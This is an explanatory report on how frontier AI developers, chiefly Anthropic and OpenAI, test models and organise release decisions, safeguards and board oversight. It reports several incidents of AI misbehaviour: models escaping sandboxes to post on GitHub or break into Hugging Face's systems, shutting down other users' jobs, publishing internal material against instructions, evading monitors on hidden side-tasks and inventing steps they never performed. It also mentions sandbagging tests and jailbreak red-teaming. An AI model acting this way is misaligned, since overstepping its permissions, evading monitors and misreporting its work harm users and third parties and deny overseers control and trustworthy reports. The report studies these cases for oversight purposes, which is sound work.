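# How AI developers review evaluation results and decide whether to release a model

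## What is decided when an AI company releases a model?

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. A company trains the model by running huge amounts of text, images and other data through specialised chips and adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Releasing the model means giving people outside the company a way to use it, through an app, through a paid connection for programmers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Before release, the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack important computer systems, and whether it misbehaves without being asked to. Someone inside the company then uses the results to decide whether to release the model.

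A company can release a model to everyone or only to selected customers, block some of its abilities, delay the release, or keep the model in-house. The law mostly leaves this choice to the company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, found that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are public policies on how they will handle severe risks. The report found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Much therefore depends on how the company organises the decision internally.

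### From training to general release

Bengio and colleagues divide the development and deployment of a model into stages. Developers collect data, then spend weeks or months on pre-training, which gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training they refine its behaviour, alternating between adjustments and tests. They then build the model into a usable product, deploy it, and continue to monitor and update it. Deployment can be external, for customers or the public, or internal, for the company's own staff, and internal use often comes first.

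Anthropic's conduct in the first half of 2026 shows how many separate decisions this sequence involves. Most of this account comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the public document in which Anthropic reports the model's test results. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be far stronger than earlier ones. Until then, Anthropic had let staff use a new version as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. This time it kept the model out of tools that would let the model act on company systems, limited access to a small group, and set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might do damage inside the company. A team of specialists in security, model behaviour and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for signs that the model was deliberately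 underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. The team compiled the findings into a single recommendation to go ahead. Research leaders reviewed it and lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

Anthropic decided separately whether to give outsiders access to Mythos Preview. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's leaders based this restriction on their own judgement, and the company noted in the system card that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it.

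Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched a successor model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for everyone, had extra safeguards around cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, had the same weights with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had gone from deeming no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The new model was modestly stronger than the one Anthropic had withheld in April, but Anthropic's launch announcement said the safeguards had improved and were "now robust enough for a general release".

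Even that was not final, because Anthropic later suspended access to both configurations and then restored it. In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model acting against its developer's intentions would cause a catastrophe. The estimate went from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain.

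### Evaluations, thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

The biology tests on Mythos 5, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two configurations, are a good introduction to the basic vocabulary.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. The ones discussed here mostly test abilities that could cause severe harm. In one, six biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three expert teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise, though six teams is a small sample. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days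 without AI. The task was a benign stand-in, and the worry is that the same help would serve someone designing a disease.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, described in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The rice exercise was the strongest single piece of evidence that the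 model had reached CB-2. No score settled the question, so people had to weigh conflicting results.

Anthropic also had to decide what its CB-2 threshold meant. In April, the definition covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, and Anthropic acknowledged that a very literal reading would already include Mythos Preview and many other models. It said it would probably revise the text to match its intentions. By June, the definition was based on whether a model could replace scarce experts.

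*Safeguards* are the measures that keep a capable model from causing harm. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older, less capable model. Anthropic tuned them to err on the side of blocking, and reported that they are triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Safeguards need their own tests. Outsiders paid by Anthropic to break the cybersecurity protections spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all the protections. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short initial test.

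*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. Anthropic thought that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not believe that such states were prioritizing this. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons to be low, though higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. Whoever approves the release accepts the residual risk, a decision that test results cannot settle.

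A threshold can apply to internal use and development as well as public launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before outsiders can use it and, in the case of cybersecurity, before staff use it on a large scale. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

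### Who tests, who reviews, who decides and who oversees

Most of the testers who run the evaluations work for the company, though developers also bring in outside groups and government institutes. Reviewers then examine the evidence and advise the executive or small group of executives who make the decision. At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders that can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The board of directors oversees how executives use their power to decide, a task OpenAI gives to a board committee.

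Companies divide these decisions differently. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model changes the company's published assessment of risk. This determination is narrower than a decision about whether to launch the model.

The roles can also overlap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparative assessment of company policies, quotes Amazon's rules. Under them, testers who find that a model exceeds a threshold report this to the company's lawyers, its head of security and the senior vice president in charge of model development, whose team built the model. Top executives then review the safeguards and make the "go/no-go decision". The assessment found no clear mention of anyone whose job is to advise and challenge management, and scored Amazon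 at 10 percent on that point.

### When oversight is informed

In these roles, the people with more authority over the release know less about the evaluations. The testers know the most because they have read the transcripts, and they know which test broke halfway through and which was too easy to mean much. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's specialists inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand, and the resulting system card is more than 240 pages long. An executive approving a launch will read a much shorter summary, and a director will read an even shorter one. Each summary leaves out details, and its writer can cut caveats more easily than conclusions.

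A leader who saw only the recommendation from the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview would have missed two important test results and a gap in the testing. The team recommended that staff use proceed, having found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning no sign that the model was steadily pursuing aims of its own. But the same tests found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. Anthropic later found in a retrospective that the review had also put too little pressure on the model during long stretches of independent work, the setting that worried the team most.

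The interests of the people who write the summaries also matter. They may have spent months building the model, hold shares in the company, or know that a launch date is near. Anthropic wrote that its priority with Fable 5 was to release it safely as soon as it could, even if that meant overly broad safeguards. That is a reasonable aim for a business, and Anthropic made the classifiers more cautious to allow for the speed. But someone who shares that aim has a reason to put the reassuring result in the first paragraph and the awkward one in an appendix, and can do so without writing anything false.

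Oversight is *informed* when the person who decides knows the evidence, its weaknesses, any dissent and the options, and has time to use them. The evidence should include results as well as a verdict. Some developers plan to present it as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The decision-maker also needs to know how strongly the results support the conclusion. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most concrete tests. Anthropic's judgement therefore relied on trend lines, which it called highly noisy, and on staff impressions, which it called inherently subjective. An executive who reads "risk remains low" needs to know that the conclusion rests on this kind of evidence.

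Dissent matters because a recommendation that reports only the prevailing view hides how close the decision was. Options matter because a manager who can choose only between launching and cancelling will usually launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the decision as whether, how and under what conditions to release, and its alternatives include gradual release and restricted access. Anthropic chose options of this kind in both April and June. Time matters too, and the retrospective on the 24-hour review found that the short window had "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures". Someone with all five can still decide badly, but the mistake is then one of judgement, and others can hold that person accountable for it.

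### When staff already use the model

Reviewing a model only before its public release is too late to address some of the risk. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, partly because automating AI research is so valuable to them. By 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had first-hand experience of such internal use.

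The 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, which emerged only once staff were using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a user asked the model to stop a single test job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. In another, it published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was taking reckless shortcuts to complete its tasks and had no hidden goal. The company also admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first gave staff access.

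OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar surprise with an unreleased model that the company had built to work alone for long periods. Staff told the model to post some results only to an internal chat channel, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited internal use.

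Outsiders see little of internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts it with public release, where people can see and criticize problems and companies often respond with improvements. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) proposed that developers report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. Pressure for earlier review has since extended to training. In August 2026, with early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

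## How does a test result reach the person who decides at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, test results go through an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), before they reach the chief executive. Version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets out this route. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The new version does not seem to have appeared yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company still used the existing framework to rate a new model in September, and the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from early October to early November include no replacement. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets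 new laws, builds on the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 is therefore still the fullest public account of how OpenAI decides, although in November 2026 the company added reviews at earlier points in a model's life.

### Which models OpenAI tests, and how

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. For each, staff write a threat model that describes how the ability could lead to severe harm, and SAG approves it.

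Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to offer to outsiders goes through OpenAI's review procedure. So does an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, if it is a big enough advance, even when only staff will use it. An old model goes through again if OpenAI changes how it can be used so much that the earlier reports no longer apply, for example by publishing the weights. Small updates usually skip the procedure unless their abilities jump unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides when it is unclear whether a model is covered.

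Testers begin with automated tests, which OpenAI calls *scalable evaluations* because they can keep up with frequent releases. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. As a hypothetical example, OpenAI might decide that a model that scores at least 70 percent on questions about laboratory troubleshooting may be able to help a beginner make a known pathogen. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for anyone to change it after seeing the model's score.

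The scores are still only proxies, because OpenAI cannot ask a beginner to build a weapon and tests parts of the task instead. Its biology tests cover five stages: forming the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it.

Testers also try to find the most a determined attacker could get from the model. They use its strongest settings, the best supporting software available and a version that almost never refuses, because otherwise a low score might mean only that the model had declined to answer. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

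### What SAG does with the Capabilities Report

Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report (formerly called the Preparedness Scorecard), along with anything that should affect how SAG interprets them, such as a weakness in a test. SAG combines the indicative results with what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the testing methods were.

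SAG can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend the matching safeguards, or find that it has not and recommend no further action. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a *deep dive*, which is slower and might involve experts trying to extract dangerous help from the model, a study in a biology laboratory, or an evaluation by an outside organisation.

The indicative thresholds limit SAG mainly when a score exceeds them. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has not crossed as an option for cases where the automated scores stayed below their thresholds. The natural reading is that if a score goes above, SAG should either accept that the model has crossed or order a deep dive to find out. If the scores stay below, SAG "may" clear the model but does not have to. OpenAI introduces the possible findings with "These can include", which leaves room for others.

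A high score can prompt concern, but people decide the rating. This is sensible when the tests are imperfect, but it also means that a deep dive can overturn a worrying score, so much depends on who designs the deep dive. The Safety Advisory Group may, but need not, seek an independent expert's opinion on the evidence. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators to test the abilities it tracks if it thinks a launch warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

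### The Safeguards Report

If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for SAG's formal finding. Staff list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. For each safeguard, they also choose a way to measure how well it works and a standard it has to meet.

They consider harm by malicious users separately from harm that a misaligned model might cause by itself. For malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, OpenAI might argue that the model cannot carry out a long task alone, reliably follows instructions, or lacks the permissions to do damage.

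The result is the Safeguards Report. Under the framework, OpenAI includes four things in it:

- the ways in which severe harm could come about, each matched to the safeguards and security controls meant to prevent it
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations of the information

The last item is reserved for caveats, so a report that omits them is incomplete. The separate report also corrects a weakness in the first version of the framework, under which OpenAI reran the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls that method flawed. A model that refuses every test question will score badly, but a single good jailbreak could bring the ability back. Version 2 therefore requires evidence about each safeguard.

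SAG weighs the report against the model's level of ability and the threat model. It also considers what other developers have already released, because a dangerous ability freely available elsewhere changes how much risk OpenAI's launch adds. It can then recommend deployment, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release.

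None of these options is a simple recommendation against release. Under the framework, when SAG finds the safeguards inadequate, it should suggest what would make the release acceptable, and OpenAI wants its requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". These suggestions give the decision-maker more information to act on than a refusal would. But if SAG thought that no available safeguard was good enough, it would have to make a recommendation that OpenAI has not described.

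The standard for approval is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI attaches no probability to this phrase. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor, but complained that the passages on safeguards mostly gave no level of assurance and so were not much of a commitment. The criticism is fair, because two members of SAG could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough, and the framework would not help them settle it. This makes it more important who sits on SAG and who makes the final decision.

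### Who decides, and who can reverse the decision

SAG's recommendation and its reasons go to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to launch, accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf, and is responsible for resourcing the work on safeguards.

OpenAI promises to document the reports SAG receives, SAG's decision and its reasoning, and staff can request a summary. For major launches, it also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, redacted where it considers this necessary. The framework does not require the chief executive to reply to SAG in writing when rejecting its advice, or require OpenAI to disclose the rejection publicly. A reader of a system card may therefore see the reasons for a release without learning whether SAG agreed with them.

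The board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and require reports from leadership. Under version 2, the board as a whole has the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit above the company. Its chair is the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

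There is some evidence that the committee uses its position. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quoted Kolter's testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before a final review. The campaigners call this limited evidence. They also describe the committee's power as wider than version 2 suggests, saying it can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release.

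Kolter's account matters because version 2 of the framework does not require the chief executive to take a launch to the committee beforehand. The power to reverse a decision is much less useful after a release, especially if OpenAI has published the weights and anyone can keep a copy. If the committee regularly does a final review before launch, its oversight is stronger than the framework provides for, but it depends on a practice the framework does not require.

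### An adviser without a veto

Appendix B of the framework describes SAG's position. OpenAI leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The role of chair is meant to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so SAG can give advice without a majority. OpenAI calls for a "diversity of perspectives" among the members but sets no minimum size for the group and reserves no seat for anyone from outside the company.

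According to the appendix, leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, so SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A filibuster blocks a vote by prolonging the debate, and without this rule SAG could similarly block a decision by repeatedly asking for more tests. But the wording is broader than it needs to be to prevent such delays. It would let the chief executive stop waiting for an overdue recommendation, but also approve a launch that SAG had never seen. The rest of the framework is written as if SAG reviews every launch within its scope, and the appendix lists no conditions for making an exception.

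The first argument for an advisory body is speed. OpenAI releases models often, and a committee with a veto could delay a launch or an urgent safety fix for as long as its members disagreed. The framework has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, in which SAG handles a report urgently and its chair works with leadership on any immediate response.

Another advantage of a single decision-maker is clear responsibility. If ten people vote for a release and it goes badly, each can blame the other nine. When one person decides, the board knows whom to question, and the specialists can concentrate on what the evidence shows. Specialists in biology or computer security are well placed to judge whether a safeguard works, but they have no special authority to say how much risk the public should bear in return for a useful product. It is far from obvious that a chief executive has that authority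 either.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) depends on the chief executive it advises, who chooses its members, decides each year whether they stay, and controls the money for the safeguards they recommend. This can affect SAG's advice even if nobody makes a threat. A member who has argued against two launches may hesitate to argue against a third, and a chief executive who wants fewer objections can appoint people who raise fewer.

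A veto would not solve this by itself, because leadership could still replace SAG's members when their terms ended. It might even make the appointments more political, since they would matter more. Giving the board a say in who sits on SAG and letting SAG report directly to the SSC would probably help more. Version 2 provides for neither. SAG sends its recommendations to leadership, and the SSC asks leadership for reports. OpenAI promises the SSC "visibility into processes", which may include SAG's own papers. If it does not, the directors could have to rely on the chief executive to disclose having overruled SAG.

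Besides advising, SAG has the final say on whether a model is covered and approves the threat models on which the thresholds are based. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed SAG and the SSC as bodies that "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The three were safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed. They had worked under the framework and evidently saw SAG's role as more than advisory.

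SAG also relies on the people who write its reports, and their place in the company has changed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to develop threat models and run capability evaluations within its safety organisation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In July 2026, the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team that month, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026).

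The merger matters for SAG even without the disputed part. Appendix B makes SAG responsible for the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader", and one executive now sits above both the people who build the models and the people who measure their danger. This may help safety staff see problems earlier, since they work closer to training, but it also removes a level at which the two groups could have disagreed as equals.

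### A real decision: ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, three months after publishing version 2 of the framework, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that combined two earlier ones: deep research, which carried out long online research tasks, and Operator, which could use a web browser. ChatGPT agent could also run code in a terminal and connect to a user's files, for instance on Google Drive. The framework clearly applies to it, since it is a new model in the same family as OpenAI's o3 and can take new kinds of action.

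To reach High in biology and chemistry, a model must meaningfully help a "novice", someone with only basic technical training, create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is what that person could do with the tools of 2021. This is hard to establish because an automated test can show that a model answers laboratory questions well, but a beginner also has to obtain materials, handle them and recover from mistakes.

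OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way, but it treated the launch as High as a precaution and activated the safeguards for that level. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI had treated a launch as High in this field, and the model appeared riskier than earlier ones on some safety tests.

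OpenAI acted as though the model had crossed the threshold because it could not rule this out. That decision does not quite match any of the findings that version 2 lists for SAG, though the list's open wording allows for it. OpenAI did not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it did not hold the product back until a deep dive gave a definite answer. The reasoning is sound, because the risk of helping someone make a weapon is worse than the risk of unnecessary refusals for some users.

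With this precaution in place, OpenAI had to establish before launching the product that its safeguards were good enough for a model that might be at High, but it no longer had to establish exactly how capable the model was. Version 2 requires a Safeguards Report, protections against misuse that meet the High standard before outsiders get access, and security controls strong enough to protect the weights. It also calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model is rated High and can carry out long tasks without human direction.

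Outsiders could see OpenAI's cautious rating, but they could not fully check the safeguards on which the decision to launch rested. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's analysis of the system card, says OpenAI did not state whether it claimed to have the High security controls in place, and that the standard was too vague for anyone outside to disprove such a claim. OpenAI also said nothing about misalignment safeguards and did not appear to measure the ability that would trigger them. This was a real gap for a product whose selling point was that it could act by itself.

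OpenAI soon repeated this exception. When it released GPT-5, it treated the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". By August 2026, OpenAI was treating even an update of two existing models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and it applied the safeguards it had already documented for GPT-5.6. This is consistent with Version 2, which says that most launches may need few safeguards beyond those already in place.

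Reusing safeguards saves work and lets OpenAI improve one set of protections over time. Once a High rating is routine, the automated tests mostly confirm what SAG already assumes. SAG then has to decide two harder questions, whether the old safeguards still work for a stronger model and whether that model has reached Critical. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

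### Reviews before staff use and before release

A procedure built mainly around launches can miss a model that nobody plans to launch. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had not been monitoring it because, as Constantin reported, the company had underestimated what it could do.

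After this, OpenAI tightened its requirements for training, testing and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. It had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

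In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sealed environment without internet access. It relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff start using the model, most of that isolation is removed, and the model can reach the internet and the company's internal Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, because the model can now affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products.

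The review before staff use therefore concentrates on alignment and on how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that does not. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. In others, OpenAI replays records of staff work with Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model behaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company used more than 54,000 such tasks for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI called the check on that model "a blocking alignment evaluation process", meaning that staff could not start using the model until the check was complete.

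OpenAI runs further alignment and safety evaluations before public release. For its most advanced models, it uses an automated system to attack the safeguards again, and for the most capable, it also brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts that its monitors raised during staff use, according to 日本時事新聞. This review gives the person who decides a record of how the model behaved during real work, which version 2 did not specifically provide for. Such a record is useful because some failures come to light only in staff use, as those of OpenAI's long-running model did.

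SAG has a looser role in the new reviews than under version 2, where it is supposed to review every launch within the framework's scope. In the new reviews, SAG *may* check the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. These reviews cover decisions that SAG would seldom have seen before, especially the move from research to staff use. But if SAG checks only some decisions, somebody has to choose which, and a problem that looks minor to the research team may never reach SAG.

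Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an account of a safeguard failure, whether or not it caused damage. SAG has gained the power to decide when people disagree about publishing it.

OpenAI also wants to review the evidence before it continues training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback. OpenAI ultimately wants this documentation to be a safety case, but calls that "an aspirational north star" and admits that AI is difficult to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The company said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. That framework will have to specify who can stop a training run when the documentation is inadequate, and whether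 the chief executive can continue the run without hearing from SAG.

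## How do Anthropic, Google and other developers arrange the decision?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, make the decision. They have no standing committee to advise them, whereas at OpenAI one person decides after hearing from a committee. Until early 2026, Anthropic's two executives approved reports on a particular model before its release. They now approve a periodic report on all the company's models, and Anthropic can release new models between reports.

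### Anthropic's procedure until early 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force from 14 May 2025 until February 2026. Under it, staff first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested fully. One sign was a fourfold gain in effective compute, which combines training computing power with improvements in algorithms. Six months of accumulated refinements also counted, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could order full testing in any case.

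Full testing had four parts. Staff had to map the likely routes to severe harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw out those skills. They also had to forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic wanted this done within about a month.

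Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff who wanted to keep the existing safeguards had to argue in a Capability Report, which also set out the evaluation results, that the model was still sufficiently far from every capability threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, by contrast, a high score prompts reviewers to ask whether a model has crossed one.

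A second document, the Safeguards Report, covered the protections, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model needed at least ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had a deployment standard to protect against persistent attempts at misuse, and a security standard to protect against theft of the weights by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but not elite state hackers.

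Both reports went to the chief executive and the RSO, who made the "ultimate determination" and settled any questions about deployment. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before acting. The LTBT is a group of trustees, separate from the shareholders, that Anthropic set up with the power to elect members of the board. The requirement gave both bodies a chance to object, but the policy set no waiting period and gave neither a vote.

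Anthropic asked internal teams and outside experts to comment on each report, mainly to improve its future methods. On high-stakes questions, the chief executive and the RSO would "likely" seek comments before deciding. In ordinary cases, they might already have decided by the time critics commented, which was a weakness of the process.

The policy also left open what would happen if the two deciders disagreed. Since they had to make the determination together, either could presumably block a release. But the RSO was a member of staff, and Anthropic set no rule on who could appoint or dismiss the RSO. If the chief executive could do so, the RSO would be less able to oppose a release than the joint decision requirement suggests.

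Anthropic promised to restrict both deployment and further training if the safeguards fell short. The two executives could approve interim measures, such as having a less capable model answer questions in one field, and had to share the plan with the board and the Trust. As a last resort, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, though it expected to need this rarely.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

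Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had been able to rule out that its earlier models had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that was enough to require the stronger safeguards, even though Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

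OpenAI reached a similar result with ChatGPT agent two months later, but its framework did not quite provide for a precautionary rating, whereas Anthropic was following a rule it had written beforehand. Under that rule, an ambiguous test result leads to stronger safeguards, which is useful because people gain little by prolonging the argument about what the result means. Someone still has to judge when the evidence is good enough to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and the rule sets no numerical standard for that.

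Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the launch. Version 2.2 removed "sophisticated insiders" from the list of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop, meaning people who have continuing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only insiders working for a state. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument is plausible, but when a company relaxes a standard just before it first has to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has corrected the standard or fitted it to what it could achieve in time. The chief executive and the RSO could not make the change alone, because amendments needed the board's approval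 after consultation with the LTBT.

A more serious problem with the ASL-3 safeguards came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

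A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so anyone looking for a dangerous exchange later would have to search the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop. Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 remained.

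Those results are fairly reassuring about what happened, though they depend on a model's ability to recognise dangerous requests. They are less reassuring about the procedure. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, compensated. The contractors had unprotected models for eleven months, with poor vetting and no usable logs. Executives who approve safeguards depend on somebody to check that the safeguards are switched on for every group of users.

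### From release reports to Risk Reports

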